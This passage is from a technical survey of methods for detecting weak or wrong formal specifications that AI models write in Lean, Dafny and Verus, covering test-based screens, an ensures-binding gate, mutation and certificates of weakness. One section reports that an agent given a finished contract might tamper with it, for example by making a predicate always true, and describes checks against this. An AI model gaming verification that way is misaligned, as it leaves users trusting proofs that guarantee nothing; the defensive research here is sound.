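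Results from the proof assistant Rocq also show how hard it can be to prove every test. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, wrote specifications for all 164 tasks in HumanEval, a set of Python exercises, and had experts review them. They asked six language models to prove that these specifications accept the expected outputs, with an average of 756 test cases per task. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, proved the first test case for 124 specifications but every test case for only 50. Rejecting every specification with a failed proof would have discarded about 70% of these expert-reviewed specifications, so Yang and colleagues treat such failures as inconclusive.

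They also test for weak specifications with ten wrong outputs per task, produced by running mutants of the reference program. A language model first judges whether the specification accepts the wrong output, and tries to prove that it does only if the judgment is yes. A wrong judgment can therefore let a weak specification through. The specifications written by the best model passed both kinds of test on 28% of the tasks. That figure probably understates how many were right, because proofs of the expected outputs are so hard to find.

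### Specifications that Lean can run

Other systems combine proof and execution. *AuxSpec* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists several in its comparison of related work. One is Verus-SpecGym, an environment by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI agents write specifications for Verus. It tries the verifier on each test case first and uses execution if the verifier is inconclusive. VERINA's evaluation also tries proof before testing.

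A specification can be run on examples only if a computer can evaluate it, and many natural specifications can't be evaluated. For example, a specification may claim that some number exists, which trying numbers one by one can't refute. LeetProof searches the formula for a limit on the number, such as the length of an array. If Lean can prove that the limit holds, the tester tries every value below it. This covers common patterns but not all cases.

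AuxSpec has two versions of each postcondition. The declarative version describes the right answer in whatever logical terms are clearest, and the executable version is a function that returns true or false. A theorem states that the two agree on every valid input and every output. Once Lean accepts a proof of this theorem, tests can run on the executable version without a separate proof for each.

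In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the input is a list of 0s, 1s and 2s. The task is to count the ways to pick at least one 0, then at least one 1, then at least one 2, in the order they appear. For [0, 1, 2, 2] there are three ways, since the choice can include either of the 2s or both. The declarative version refers to sets of natural numbers in general, which a computer can't enumerate. The executable version goes through all 2ⁿ subsets of the n positions in the list, which is practical only because the test inputs are short. The proof has to show that restricting the search to these positions excludes no valid choices.

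The required output is the count modulo 1,000,000,007, as is common in programming contests when answers get large. The postcondition correctly requires the result to equal the remainder. If it had only required the result and the count to have the same remainder, it would have had the same weakness as the example with 1,000,003.

Wang and colleagues used AI models to produce specifications of this kind for 3,037 LeetCode tasks. For 35.5% of them, Lean's own mechanisms derive the executable version from the declarative one, so the two agree by construction. The others need a separate proof, with a median length of 112 lines. Where usage was recorded, an AI agent typically took about eight minutes per proof. This is slow for a screen, although each specification needs the proof only once. Wang and colleagues therefore skip the proof during generation and training and rely on tests and language-model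 judges.

### What the AuxSpec tests missed

Each AuxSpec task has nine test cases: three valid inputs with the right output, three valid inputs with a wrong output, and three invalid inputs. The right outputs come from a reference solution, so a model that misreads the task can't change them to match its specification. In LeetProof, the same model writes the specification and many of the tests, so a misreading is more likely to affect both.

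Of 3,195 executable postconditions, only four failed solely because they accepted a wrong output, all because a conversion step lost part of the data. But the model had seen the wrong outputs in its instructions, so it could write postconditions that rejected them. The experiment doesn't show how many weak specifications the same tests would catch if the model hadn't seen the wrong outputs.

Eight drafts across five tasks failed only because they accepted an input that the test labeled invalid. In four of these tasks, the test was wrong and the input was valid. The repair step still narrowed the precondition to exclude the input. A false rejection usually wastes a good specification, but here it led the model to replace a correct precondition with an incorrect one.

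When Wang and colleagues later tried to prove that the two versions agree, they found errors in 31 of the 3,037 tasks. All 31 had passed the tests and the judging models. In 19 cases the error was in the declarative version, which the tests never run. One condition was meant to require that for every i below n, A holds exactly when B does. Lean parsed it as "(i < n → A) ↔ B". When i is n or more, the part in brackets is automatically true, so the condition required B to hold for those i too. No output could satisfy it, but the text looked right, and a human reviewer also missed the error.

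Proving that two versions agree does not reveal errors they share. One of the researchers reviewed 300 of the tasks against their descriptions. Together, the review and the proof attempts found 14 errors in specifications. In nine of these cases, Lean had already accepted a proof that the two versions agreed, because both contained the same misunderstanding of the task.

Wang and colleagues also used the tests and judging models to train specification-writing models through reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that pass. They gave no reward for answers hard-coded to the test inputs. Before this training, a 27-billion-parameter model produced an acceptable specification within four attempts on 14.3% of held-out tasks. After the training, which also included imitating accepted examples, it did so on 84.3%.

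Two reviewers then examined 100 accepted specifications from this model and a smaller one. They found 90 correct, and the other ten all had faulty preconditions. Three of these omitted a guarantee that the answer fits in a 32-bit integer, and others omitted a restriction on the input's range or structure. A program proved correct under such a precondition is still correct on the intended inputs, but the prover may have to handle unintended inputs as well. The judging models had not checked the preconditions against the stated constraints, and only a few test cases covered them. Comparing the preconditions with the reference versions on random inputs had also missed the errors, because those inputs rarely came near the missing limits.

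## Checking that a verified program's contract refers to its specification

Some faulty contracts can be found without test cases because they never mention the specification. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) report this problem in their own system, VCG, in which language models write Dafny specifications, programs and proofs. One file defined the right answer, and Dafny had accepted the program in another file, but the program's postconditions didn't use the definition. In an internal audit, about 27% of the components that Dafny had accepted had this fault, although the researchers caution that the estimate still needs checking against the original records. They then asked what Dafny's acceptance had established in a pipeline built by others.

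### Three levels and a gate

Vempaty and colleagues distinguish three levels. At the first, the verifier accepts the program. At the second, at least one postcondition names a predicate (a named condition on some values) or function that the specification defines. At the third, the specification matches what the user wanted.

The absolute-value method can be written in this style:

```
predicate IsAbs(x: int, y: int) {
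  y >= 0 && (y == x || y == -x)
}

method Abs(x: int) returns (y: int)
  ensures IsAbs(x, y)
```

If the last line is missing, IsAbs is still defined, but Dafny doesn't check the method against it. It will accept any body that terminates and can't crash, including `y := -7`.

A check that Vempaty and colleagues call the ensures-binding gate tests for the second level. Let E₁, …, Eₙ be the method's postconditions, Ids(Eᵢ) the names that appear in Eᵢ, and Preds(S) the predicates and functions that the specification S defines. The gate accepts the method if

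n ≥ 1 and, for some i, Ids(Eᵢ) contains a member of Preds(S).

One such postcondition is enough, so a method may also have others, like `y >= 0`. The gate parses the program, collects the names defined in the specification file and any files it includes, and looks for a match. It doesn't call a solver, and it takes less than 10 milliseconds per component. At that rate, checking all 18,008 verified components that VCG produced in the study would take about three minutes.

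### What 99.1% acceptance meant

The outside pipeline came from Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula (2025), in *Dafny as Verification-Aware Intermediate Language for Code Generation*. Their prototype chatbot answers a request for Python code by writing a Dafny program, verifying it with Dafny and compiling it to Python, without showing the user any Dafny. Vempaty and colleagues rebuilt the pipeline with Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model from April 2026. They ran it ten times on each of the 164 HumanEval tasks and on two other sets of Python problems.

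| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that Dafny accepted | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | about 11% |
| Accepted programs that pass the gate | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

On HumanEval, Dafny accepted 1,625 of 1,640 attempts. Only 86 of the accepted programs had a postcondition, and about 31 passed the gate.

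The prompt largely explains these numbers. Its worked example is a method that should return the position of the first 13 in a list, but it describes this only in a comment and has no postcondition. The test cases are `expect` statements in a separate method, and Claude's output mostly followed the same pattern. Dafny checks an `expect` statement when the program runs, but assumes that it holds during verification. Acceptance therefore established that the method terminates and that its operations are well defined, for example that it never reads past the end of a list, but not that it finds the first 13.

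If the prompt had used `assert` instead, as in Faria and colleagues' workflow, Dafny would have rejected nearly all of the tests for lack of a postcondition.

Vempaty and colleagues blame the use of the acceptance rate as a measure of quality, not the pipeline. Li and colleagues had relied on tests to evaluate their prototype, which solved 127 of the 164 tasks with an older model. Their paper also contains a contract of the kind the gate looks for. It requires the result to equal `fibfibFunc(n)`, a function that defines a variant of the Fibonacci sequence.

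In the rebuilt pipeline, 92.6% of HumanEval attempts passed the basic tests. Accepted programs without a postcondition passed more often than those with one (94.2% against 80.2%), so the gate can't be used to predict whether a program works. It only indicates whether the proof could have covered the specification. The comparison isn't evidence that postconditions do harm, since only 86 programs had one and the model may have added them on harder tasks.

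The 5.3% figure is more reliable than the 1.9% because a method with no postcondition guarantees nothing about its result, whatever the programmer's style. Passing the gate depends on keeping the specification in separate named definitions, a convention that Li and colleagues' prompt didn't ask for.

### Good contracts rejected and empty ones accepted

The gate can reject a good contract. For Abs, a contract that puts `y >= 0` and `y == x || y == -x` directly in the postcondition means the same as the one with IsAbs, but the gate rejects it because it names no predicate. The gate also rejects `ensures r == 2 * x` on a method that doubles a number. On HumanEval, about 55 accepted programs had a postcondition and still failed the gate. Vempaty and colleagues don't claim that these contracts were weaker than the ones that passed.

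In a system like VCG, this kind of false rejection is easy to fix, because the model can move the condition into a named predicate and try again. In a pipeline that normally writes its conditions inline, the gate would reject most good contracts, so it would be safer to check only that the contract has a postcondition.

The gate also accepts contracts that don't constrain the result. If the body of IsAbs is replaced by `true`, the gate still accepts the contract because the postcondition names IsAbs, and Dafny will verify a method body of `y := 0`. In an example from the paper, a method should return the largest number in a list, and its postcondition names the predicate MaxCorrect. But MaxCorrect only requires the result to be non-negative, so a method that returns 0 for [5, 3, 7] passes both Dafny and the gate.

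The rule only checks for a name, so `IsAbs(x, y) || true` would also pass. The gate ignores preconditions, so it can pass a contract that is vacuous because its precondition is always false. *VerusEval* (2026) warns about this case.

*AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related problem that an AI agent given a finished contract might tamper with it to make the proof easier. The system checks that every original precondition and postcondition is still in the file. It also searches the text for constructs that let Dafny skip a proof, such as `assume`. An agent could pass both checks by leaving a postcondition unchanged but rewriting the predicate it uses to be always true, so a language model reviews the file for such tricks. The first check also allows new clauses, so by itself it wouldn't stop an agent from adding a precondition that no input can meet.

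### Programs that passed the gate and failed hidden tests

In their second experiment, Vempaty and colleagues measured how often code that passes the gate still gets the task wrong. They used VCG, again with Claude Opus 4.7, to write Dafny programs and translate them into Rust. VCG runs the gate in its proof loop. In this configuration, every component must have a proof and pass the gate, and the program must pass the examples in the task description.

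On MBPP-Rust, a set of 208 basic exercises, 1,080 of 2,080 attempts produced a fully verified program, but 124 of those programs (11.48%) failed hidden tests that the system had not seen. On 687 LeetCode problems from VeriContest, a harder benchmark, 1,545 of 6,870 attempts produced a fully verified program, and 229 of those (14.82%) failed hidden tests.

These failures can have causes other than specification errors. Dafny proved that each component meets its contract, so a program that gives a wrong answer may have a contract that permits it. But VCG splits a task into components, and components that each meet a correct contract can still be combined wrongly. The translation to Rust or the code that connects the program to the tests may also introduce an error. The expected answer in the test may be wrong, or the program may run out of time or memory. Vempaty and colleagues list such causes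 but don't estimate how many failures each accounts for.

In AxDafny, Breen and colleagues compiled 127 verified Dafny programs for easy and medium competition problems to Python and ran them on the original tests. Of these, 89 failed, all because they exceeded a time or memory limit. Their contracts specified the right output but didn't limit the running time. Compiled Dafny is slow in Python, so resource limits probably explain a smaller share of VCG's failures in Rust, but that share could still be substantial.

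The failure rates also come from one model and a system the researchers built themselves. Another pipeline could pass the same gate with much better or much worse specifications.

Hidden tests can also miss a specification error, because they run the program without checking its contract. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from its evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7. The task was to find the first and last positions of a number in a sorted array, or to return [−1, −1] if the number is absent. Claude wrote a correct binary search, but its only postcondition was that the result has two entries. The program passed the verifier and every test, even though the proof established almost nothing about the answer.

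### Running the postcondition itself

VeriContest is a benchmark of 1,006 competitive programming problems from LeetCode and Codeforces. Each comes with a specification, a Rust program and a proof for the verifier Verus. Xie and colleagues built Post2Exe to check the postconditions. It translates a postcondition into a program that takes an input and an output and returns true or false. Post2Exe then runs this program on outputs known to be right or wrong, and the program should accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones.

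Testing a postcondition requires both correct and wrong outputs, as in LeetProof's tests. Correct outputs expose a postcondition that is too strong, like one in *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) that rejects −2 as the maximum of [−5, −2, −10]. But *Spec-Harness* (2026) notes that the postcondition `true` gets a perfect score on correct outputs. Only a wrong output, such as 0 for [5, 3, 7], exposes the weak MaxCorrect predicate.

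The correct outputs come from VeriContest's reference programs. Xie and colleagues produce the wrong ones in three ways:

- A language model writes five versions of the program with plausible bugs. Xie and colleagues keep a version only if it passes some of the tests for correct outputs and fails others.
- An automatic tool makes mutants, which are copies of the program with a small deliberate change, such as a swapped operator.
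- If these don't give enough wrong outputs, a script alters the correct ones directly, for example by adding 1 to a number or reversing a list.

LeetProof's uniqueness test uses random outputs and small alterations. Buggy programs add wrong answers that real mistakes produce, which may be far from the correct answer. Each VeriContest problem has, on average, about 250 correct and 2,300 wrong outputs.

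One defect Post2Exe found was in VeriContest's own specification for the task of finding a number's first and last positions in an array. The specification had conditions for results of −1 and for results of 0 or more. When the number was in the array, it did not rule out other negative results, so the postcondition accepted [−9, −8]. Xie and colleagues fixed it by requiring each entry to be −1 or non-negative.

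Post2Exe translated 854 of the 1,006 postconditions, and testing showed that 60 of these (7.0%) were too weak. Human experts had already reviewed the specifications, and Verus had accepted a correct program for each one. The experts had caught 45 faulty specifications, fewer than the tests found afterwards.

Vempaty and colleagues also applied VeriContest's checks to the 1,316 VCG programs that were fully verified and had passed the hidden tests. Only 535 (40.7%) passed all the checks, and 781 failed at least one. A program can fail without having a weak postcondition, because VeriContest also requires the precondition to be equivalent to the reference, and a missing limit on the input is enough to fail. Still, the 781 failures are more than three times the number of programs that failed the hidden tests, which suggests that the 14.82% figure substantially understates how often contract and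 task don't match.

Post2Exe needs much more preparation than the gate, including a trusted reference program and a large set of wrong outputs. A new task usually has neither. The gate needs only the specification and the program, so it makes sense to run the gate first in pipelines that keep specifications and programs separate.

Even with good test data, Post2Exe can find a weakness only if one of the wrong outputs exposes it. It would probably miss the earlier weakness involving multiples of 1,000,003. It also can't translate some postconditions, such as claims about infinitely many values. Xie and colleagues had people review the 152 postconditions it couldn't handle, and the reviewers found 13 more that were too weak. Post2Exe can't translate 5.3% of the easy LeetCode problems and 18.0% of the hard ones.

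## Showing that a Dafny specification is too weak

Post2Exe can only test a postcondition on wrong outputs that somebody has supplied. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that needs only a Dafny program and its contract. The tool looks for a second program that Dafny accepts under the same contract but that returns a different output for some input. Such a program proves that the contract is weak, even if nobody knows which output is right.

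### Weak contracts in systems written by experts

Weak specifications were a problem before AI systems wrote any. *IronFleet*, by Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues, presented a method for building distributed systems with machine-checked proofs. One of their systems, written in Dafny, keeps identical copies of a service on several machines. Networks sometimes deliver a request twice, so the code discards duplicates. As Silva and colleagues recount, other researchers later disabled this feature with a small patch, and Dafny still accepted the system because the specification did not require each request to take effect only once.

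If a request adds $10 to an account, a duplicate would add another $10. The original system never applied a duplicate, but its proof would not have caught a later edit that introduced the fault. The developers replied that they already knew about the omission and that the service running on top could discard duplicates itself.

Goldweber, Yu and colleagues (*IronSpec*, 2024) looked for such gaps more systematically. They found ten specification bugs in six verified open-source systems, and the systems' developers confirmed them. In an encryption library from Amazon Web Services, the contracts for encrypting and decrypting were so weak that Dafny would also accept versions that return a single zero byte for every input.

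Mutation exposed two of the ten bugs. Goldweber and colleagues mutate the specification and leave the program unchanged. Suppose a sorting contract requires only that each element of the output is at most as large as the next, and the program always returns the empty list. Changing "at most as large as" to "smaller than" makes the contract stricter, but the program still verifies. This hints that the original contract leaves some behavior unspecified. Goldweber and colleagues obtained 61 such hints, 13 of which pointed to behavior that the developers had left unspecified on purpose.

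Mutating specifications has an advantage over mutating programs, because a prover can often establish which of two specifications is stricter, but no general procedure can decide whether two programs behave the same. *MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) mutates programs and runs into this problem. For example, changing the test `x < 0` to `x <= 0` in the absolute-value method makes no difference, because −0 is 0. The mutant therefore verifies even under the complete contract, so its survival doesn't show that a contract is too weak.

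MutDafny applies 40 kinds of small change to a program's code. It exposed a weak contract for a method that should return the elements two arrays have in common. The contract requires everything in the result to be in both arrays, but doesn't require every common element to be in the result. MutDafny inserted a `break` at the start of the loop that collects the elements, and Dafny still accepted the method even though it now always returned an empty list.

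MutDafny produced 118,458 mutants from 794 Dafny programs, and 30,459 of them verified. Amaral and colleagues examined 284 of the verified mutants by hand. Of these, 77 revealed a weakness, 157 behaved exactly like the original, and 50 were unclear. The 77 all came from five weak specifications. The inspection took one person eight hours, and at that pace the 11,035 verified mutants in methods with postconditions would take about 310 hours. DafnyCert replaces the manual inspection with a search for an input on which the mutant and the original differ.

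### Counting the permitted outputs

Let P be the precondition and Q the postcondition. For each input x, Silva and colleagues define the set of outputs that the contract permits:

A(x) = {y : Q(x, y)}.

The specification is strong if at least one input meets P and A(x) has exactly one member for every x that meets P. It is weak if A(x) has more than one member for some x that meets P. The short contract for Abs ensures only `0 <= y`, so A(3) contains every non-negative integer. With the complete contract, A(3) = {3}. If a method changes an array instead of returning a value, the changed array counts as part of y.

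The specification can also be vacuous, meaning that no input meets P, or infeasible, meaning that A(x) is empty for some x that meets P. A verified program rules out infeasibility because it returns a permitted output for every valid input. If the program is verified and at least one valid input exists, it remains only to check whether A(x) has more than one member for some valid x.

This assumes that the method is deterministic. A method that picks its output at random could return different outputs for the same input, so different outputs would not show that they came from different programs.

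### Two calls through the contract

DafnyCert first tries to prove that there is never a second permitted output. For Abs, the test amounts to this:

```
method AbsCheck(x1: int, x2: int) returns (y1: int, y2: int)
  requires x1 == x2
  ensures y1 == y2
{
  y1 := Abs(x1);
  y2 := Abs(x2);
}
```

Dafny can use only the contract of Abs here, not the body, which would make the proof trivial. The contract guarantees only that y1 and y2 each meet the postcondition. The short contract allows y1 to be 0 and y2 to be 3, so the proof fails. It succeeds with the complete contract, which requires both to equal the absolute value of the input.

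A proof may fail only because Dafny needs a hint. For example, one method in the tests returns the sums of neighboring elements in a list. Its contract determines the length of the result and every element, but Dafny does not infer that two lists with equal elements are the same list. Adding a few lines that state the steps is enough for the proof to succeed.

The test builds on one in *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 2,389 programming problems with Dafny code. That version calls the method only once, assumes that an arbitrary value meets the postcondition, and has Dafny try to prove that this value equals the method's result. Suppose a method should return the larger of a and b, but its postcondition requires only that the result is at least a. The arbitrary value could then be larger than both a and b, so the proof fails.

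The two versions are logically equivalent, but with one call Dafny lacks some background facts about the arbitrary value, such as that an array already existed before the call. The one-call version therefore fails on a good contract for squaring every element of an array. Silva and colleagues report that this version proved 453 specifications strong in their tests, while DafnyCert proved 515.

### A second program and an input

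If the strength test fails, DafnyCert looks for positive evidence of weakness. It translates the method into Python, generates valid inputs and records the output for each. MutDafny then produces mutants, and Dafny tries to verify each one against the unchanged contract. DafnyCert runs the verified mutants on the same inputs until one returns a different output from the original.

Let M be the original program, M′ the mutant and x₀ the input on which they differ. Dafny has proved that both programs meet the contract, so Q(x₀, M(x₀)) and Q(x₀, M′(x₀)) are true. M(x₀) and M′(x₀) are therefore different members of A(x₀), so the specification is weak.

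One VeriEquivBench method, AddMinimumRungs, takes the heights of a ladder's rungs and the longest step a climber can take. It should return the smallest number of extra rungs that let the climber reach the top. The contract requires at least one rung, positive and strictly increasing heights, and a longest step of at least 1. Its only postcondition is `result >= 0`.

One mutant replaces the whole body with `result := 0`, and Dafny accepts it. The witness is a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a longest step of 1. The climber needs a rung at every height from 1 to 462, so the original returns 462, while the mutant returns 0. Both outputs meet the contract, although VeriEquivBench labels the contract strong. A single rung at height 2 would be a much smaller witness, with outputs of 1 and 0.

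LeetProof's uniqueness check also searches for a second output, but it has to evaluate the postcondition on each candidate. DafnyCert leaves the postcondition to the verifier and only has to run the precondition, so it can handle postconditions that a computer can't evaluate. But a mutant has to meet the contract on every valid input, even though a second output for one input would be enough to show weakness. For any weak contract, a suitable program exists in principle, because it can copy the original everywhere except at x₀, but a tool that makes small edits is unlikely to write it.

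### Generating inputs and checking the result

DafnyCert tries to generate 200 valid inputs per method with Hypothesis, a Python library for property-based testing. Few random arrays would meet the ladder's precondition, so DafnyCert recognizes common kinds of precondition, such as ranges, sorted order and distinct elements, and builds inputs that satisfy them. For other preconditions, it still uses trial and error.

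This produced at least one valid input for 96.4% of the methods Silva and colleagues tested, compared with 87.8% for random drawing alone. Of the 3,910 methods, the number that reached the full 200 inputs rose from 2,942 to 3,512.

The result of a successful search is a Dafny file, which Silva and colleagues call a certificate. A certificate of strength contains the method and the two-call test, with any hints. A certificate of weakness contains the method, the mutant and the input. A separate validator checks every certificate before it counts:

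- It rebuilds the file from the benchmark's own source and compares the two byte by byte, except in the spaces reserved for hints, mutants and inputs. This prevents any change to the contract.
- It rejects `assume` and similar constructs in those spaces.
- It has Dafny verify the file again. For a certificate of weakness, it also runs the file to confirm that both programs get the same valid input and return different outputs.

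For a certificate of strength, the validator also adds `assert false` at the end of the test. If Dafny can prove this, the assumptions contradict each other, and the validator rejects the certificate. This would happen for the Abs exercise with a precondition that no integer meets. Dafny can fail to detect a contradiction, so a vacuous specification might still get through.

A bug in the search can cause DafnyCert to miss a certificate, but a false certificate would require a fault in Dafny or the validator.

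### Results and cost

Silva and colleagues ran DafnyCert on 3,910 verified methods. Most came from VeriEquivBench and 218 from Dafny-Synthesis, a set of solutions to basic programming exercises with hand-labeled specifications. They later completed the missing certificates by other means so they could compare the automatic results with the complete results, in which 587 specifications were strong and 3,323 were weak.

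| Result of the automatic search | Methods | CPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Certified strong | 515 | 0.3 |
| Certified weak | 3,055 | 42.1 |
| No certificate | 340 | 15.6 |
| Total | 3,910 | 58.0 |

DafnyCert certified 3,570 methods (91.3%), including 87.7% of the strong specifications and 91.9% of the weak ones. The median time was 2.6 seconds for a strong specification and 35 seconds for a weak one, most of it spent verifying mutants. The 58.0 hours of total processing time come to about 4.8 hours with 12 processes running at once.

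The one-call equivalence check alone took 2.1 hours. Rejecting every specification it couldn't prove strong would be a decent way to screen out weak ones on this dataset. Of the 3,195 specifications it classified as weak in this way, 3,087 were weak, but that is largely because 85% of the dataset is weak. The check also failed to prove that 134 of the 587 strong specifications were strong. If only one specification in ten were weak, the same failure rate would mean about two false rejections for every weak specification caught.

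The benefit of spending the other 56 hours is a certificate of weakness that is valid whatever the mix. The certificate also gives the person or model repairing the contract a concrete input and a wrong program to work from.

### Why a default-value stub finds so much

Stubs like the one in the ladder example, which replace a method's whole body with default values, exposed most of the weak specifications found. To measure each kind of mutation's contribution, Silva and colleagues ran MutDafny's 40 kinds and nine new ones on a sample of 491 methods, exposing 404 weak specifications. Stubs alone exposed 73.3% of these, although they made up only 0.6% of the 112,734 mutants.

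Part of the explanation is that many of the contracts are weak. If a contract requires only that the result is not negative, a program can satisfy it by returning 0, which is wrong for most inputs.

Stubs are also easy to verify. The other kinds of mutation mostly make small changes, and the full set produces about 230 mutants per method. If a change falls inside a loop, the mutant still has to satisfy the original loop invariants, which may be stricter than the postcondition. Dafny can then reject a mutant even though the contract permits its output. A stub has no loop, so Dafny only checks the default values against the postcondition.

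A stub that returns a default value cannot expose a weak contract if the contract rejects that value. For example, a sorting contract might require the output to contain the right elements but allow them in any order. It rejects the empty list but accepts a mutant that swaps the first two elements of the sorted list. Swaps and stubs together exposed 82.2% of the 404 weak specifications with 1.0% of the mutants.

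Silva and colleagues needed 12 kinds of mutation and 22.7% of the mutants to expose all 404 weak specifications. They used these 12 kinds for the run on the whole dataset, with a limit of 300 seconds per method. Under that limit, the 12 kinds found more weak specifications in the sample than the full set did, 402 against 381, and took less than half the time. The full set had 96 searches time out, compared with 17 for the 12 kinds.

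For a pipeline without the resources to run the full search, stubs alone would be a sensible first screen. They would have caught 296 of the 431 weak specifications in the sample, and using them requires verifying one or two short programs per method.

### The 340 methods without a certificate

DafnyCert missed 268 weak specifications and 72 strong ones. The weak ones fall into five groups:

| Why the search found no weakness | Methods |
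|---|---|
| Input generator failed | 9 |
| MutDafny produced no mutants | 7 |
| No valid inputs found | 107 |
| Fewer than 50 valid inputs, no difference in output | 49 |
| At least 50 valid inputs, no difference in output | 96 |

Some of the nine generator failures involved large inputs. Silva and colleagues mention a precondition that requires a list of tens of thousands of elements, and a lower bound above the generator's normal range of numbers. Such preconditions exclude all small inputs, so a search limited to small cases has no valid inputs to test.

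The 107 methods without valid inputs probably have preconditions in a form the generator doesn't recognize, such as a claim that some suitable number exists. For the last group, either the inputs didn't expose a difference between a surviving mutant and the original, or all the surviving mutants were equivalent to the original. Large inputs might have helped with some of these, but the results don't separate the two causes.

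The earlier contract that fixes a count only up to multiples of 1,000,003 would probably go undetected too, whatever the inputs. To expose the weakness, a mutant would have to change the answer by exactly such a multiple, and hardly any small edit does that. Dafny would therefore reject nearly all the mutants that change the answer, which makes the contract look strict. When DafnyCert finds no certificate and Dafny has rejected every mutant, DafnyCert labels the specification strong as a fallback guess. This guess was wrong for 21 weak specifications. Silva and colleagues suggest building mutants from values that the specification permits, which might catch such cases.

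The 72 strong specifications, by contrast, failed the two-call test because Dafny could not complete the proofs without extra lines. It stopped after a median of 3.7 seconds, so a longer time limit would hardly have helped. The proofs that eventually worked needed a median of 32 extra lines, and 59 of them included a recursive lemma, a helper theorem whose proof applies the theorem itself to a smaller case.

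Silva and colleagues completed four of the 340 certificates by hand and gave the other 336 to an AI agent running Claude Sonnet 5. The validator eventually accepted all of them. Nobody had to trust the agent, because its certificates went through the same checks as DafnyCert's own. The agent cost about $90, or 27 cents per method, and using it for the entire dataset would have cost an estimated $1,048.

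### Wrong labels and strong contracts that are wrong

The certificates contradict many of the benchmarks' labels. Silva and colleagues focus on VeriEquivBench files with a single method, because the benchmark labels whole files. Of the 359 specifications labeled strong in these files, 252 (70.2%) are weak, and 88 of the 1,175 labeled weak are strong.

These labels reflect how each specification was produced, not a measurement of its strength. According to Zeng and colleagues, a language model first translated each task into a specification meant to be complete, which was labeled strong. The model then wrote a program that Dafny could verify, and that program's specification was labeled weak. Silva and colleagues inspected ten of the 88 specifications wrongly labeled weak, and all ten matched their task. In five of these cases, the version labeled strong had no postcondition.

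The 70.2% figure applies only to methods that Dafny could verify, because Silva and colleagues excluded the rest. A weak contract is usually easier to verify than a complete one, so the share may be lower among all the specifications that VeriEquivBench labels strong.

Human labels were better but had the same bias. In Dafny-Synthesis, the certificates contradict 20 of the 218 labels, and in 19 of them people had labeled a weak specification strong. Earlier work had already found problems in this benchmark. Among 50 programs written by experts, a review had faulted the specifications of five, and an equivalence check then led Zeng and colleagues to another nine with an ambiguous specification or an error in the code.

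A certificate of weakness, like a failure of LeetProof's uniqueness check, proves an error only if the task has a single right answer for each input, so even a correct label doesn't by itself show whether a contract is the right one.

A strong contract can also be wrong. The earlier contract for Abs that specifies 0 for every negative number would pass the two-call test. The remaining disagreement in Dafny-Synthesis involves another such contract, which people had labeled weak and DafnyCert proved strong. Silva and colleagues compared it with the task description and found that the one behavior it permits is not the one the task asks for.

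## Disproving machine-translated mathematical statements

The tools that found weak Dafny contracts had a program to run or mutate, but a translated mathematical theorem usually has only an informal text, a Lean statement that a model wrote from it, and perhaps a proof. Four screens need only the Lean statement. In order of increasing compute, they type-check it, test it on small values, try to prove its negation, and try to derive a contradiction from its hypotheses.

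### Four screens for a translated theorem

Type-checking catches statements that break Lean's syntax, use names that don't exist or apply an operation to the wrong kind of object. For example, one of the agents that Dougherty and colleagues used wrote `permutationOf` to state that sorting only rearranges a list. Lean rejects the file because its library has no such name for lists. The correct name is `List.Perm`.

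Type checking a translation is fast and needs no proof. Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking*, cite earlier methods in which only 4% to 57.2% of translations passed. They had GPT-4o write 50 translations of each statement, discarded those that failed the check and used a rule such as a majority vote to choose among the rest. On ProofNet, a set of 371 undergraduate exercises, this raised the share of exercises translated correctly from 31.0% to 45.1%.

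A statement can pass the type-check and be false. Here is one about natural numbers:

```
theorem sub_then_add (a b : ℕ) : a - b + b = a
```

The statement a − b + b = a is true in ordinary arithmetic, but Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and subtraction on them gives 0 whenever the result would be negative. At a = 0 and b = 1, the left side is 0 − 1 + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1 and the right side is 0. Every pair with a < b refutes the statement, so a random tester like the one for proof goals will find a counterexample almost at once. Adding the hypothesis b ≤ a or using integers fixes the statement.

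Testing only works if Lean can evaluate the statement. The claim that every continuous function is differentiable is false, but a tester can't draw a random continuous function and calculate whether it is differentiable. A prover can still refute the claim by proving its negation, that some function is continuous and not differentiable. The absolute value function is a witness. For the subtraction example, the negation is

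```
∃ a b : ℕ, a - b + b ≠ a
```

and the proof supplies 0 and 1 and lets Lean do the arithmetic. This refutes the theorem only if the negation is stated correctly.

None of these screens detects contradictory hypotheses. Suppose a model has to state that the product of two negative numbers is positive, and it uses natural numbers again:

```
theorem neg_mul_neg (a b : ℕ) (ha : a < 0) (hb : b < 0) : 0 < a * b
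```

No natural number is below 0, so the theorem is vacuous. It therefore has no counterexample, and its negation has no proof. The theorem has a very short proof, which Lean would also accept if the conclusion were a · b = 7.

To detect contradictory hypotheses, the prover keeps the hypotheses, replaces the conclusion with `False` and looks for a proof, much as DafnyCert does with `assert false`. The check is unnecessary if a tester has already found an input that satisfies all the hypotheses, because one such input shows that they are consistent. It matters most when the tester stopped without finding one, and it should be done before anyone relies on a proof of the theorem.

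*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes an open collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, 1,642 of them unsolved conjectures. The paper reports an error in a definition meant to pick out polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. The definition required the coefficient of every power of the variable to be odd, but Lean gives a polynomial a coefficient of 0 for every power above its degree, and 0 is even. No polynomial met the definition, so any theorem that assumed it would have been vacuously true. The corrected definition requires odd coefficients only for powers up to the degree.

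### Making false statements from true ones

Of the four screens, proving the negation depends most on the prover's skill, and AI provers are trained mainly on true theorems. *Learning to Disprove* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains two small models for the task. One proposes a counterexample in ordinary language, and the other writes a Lean proof that it works.

The only existing dataset for this had 1,216 problems, none of them in Lean. Li and colleagues therefore make their own by removing hypotheses from theorems that already have proofs. Take a theorem with two hypotheses:

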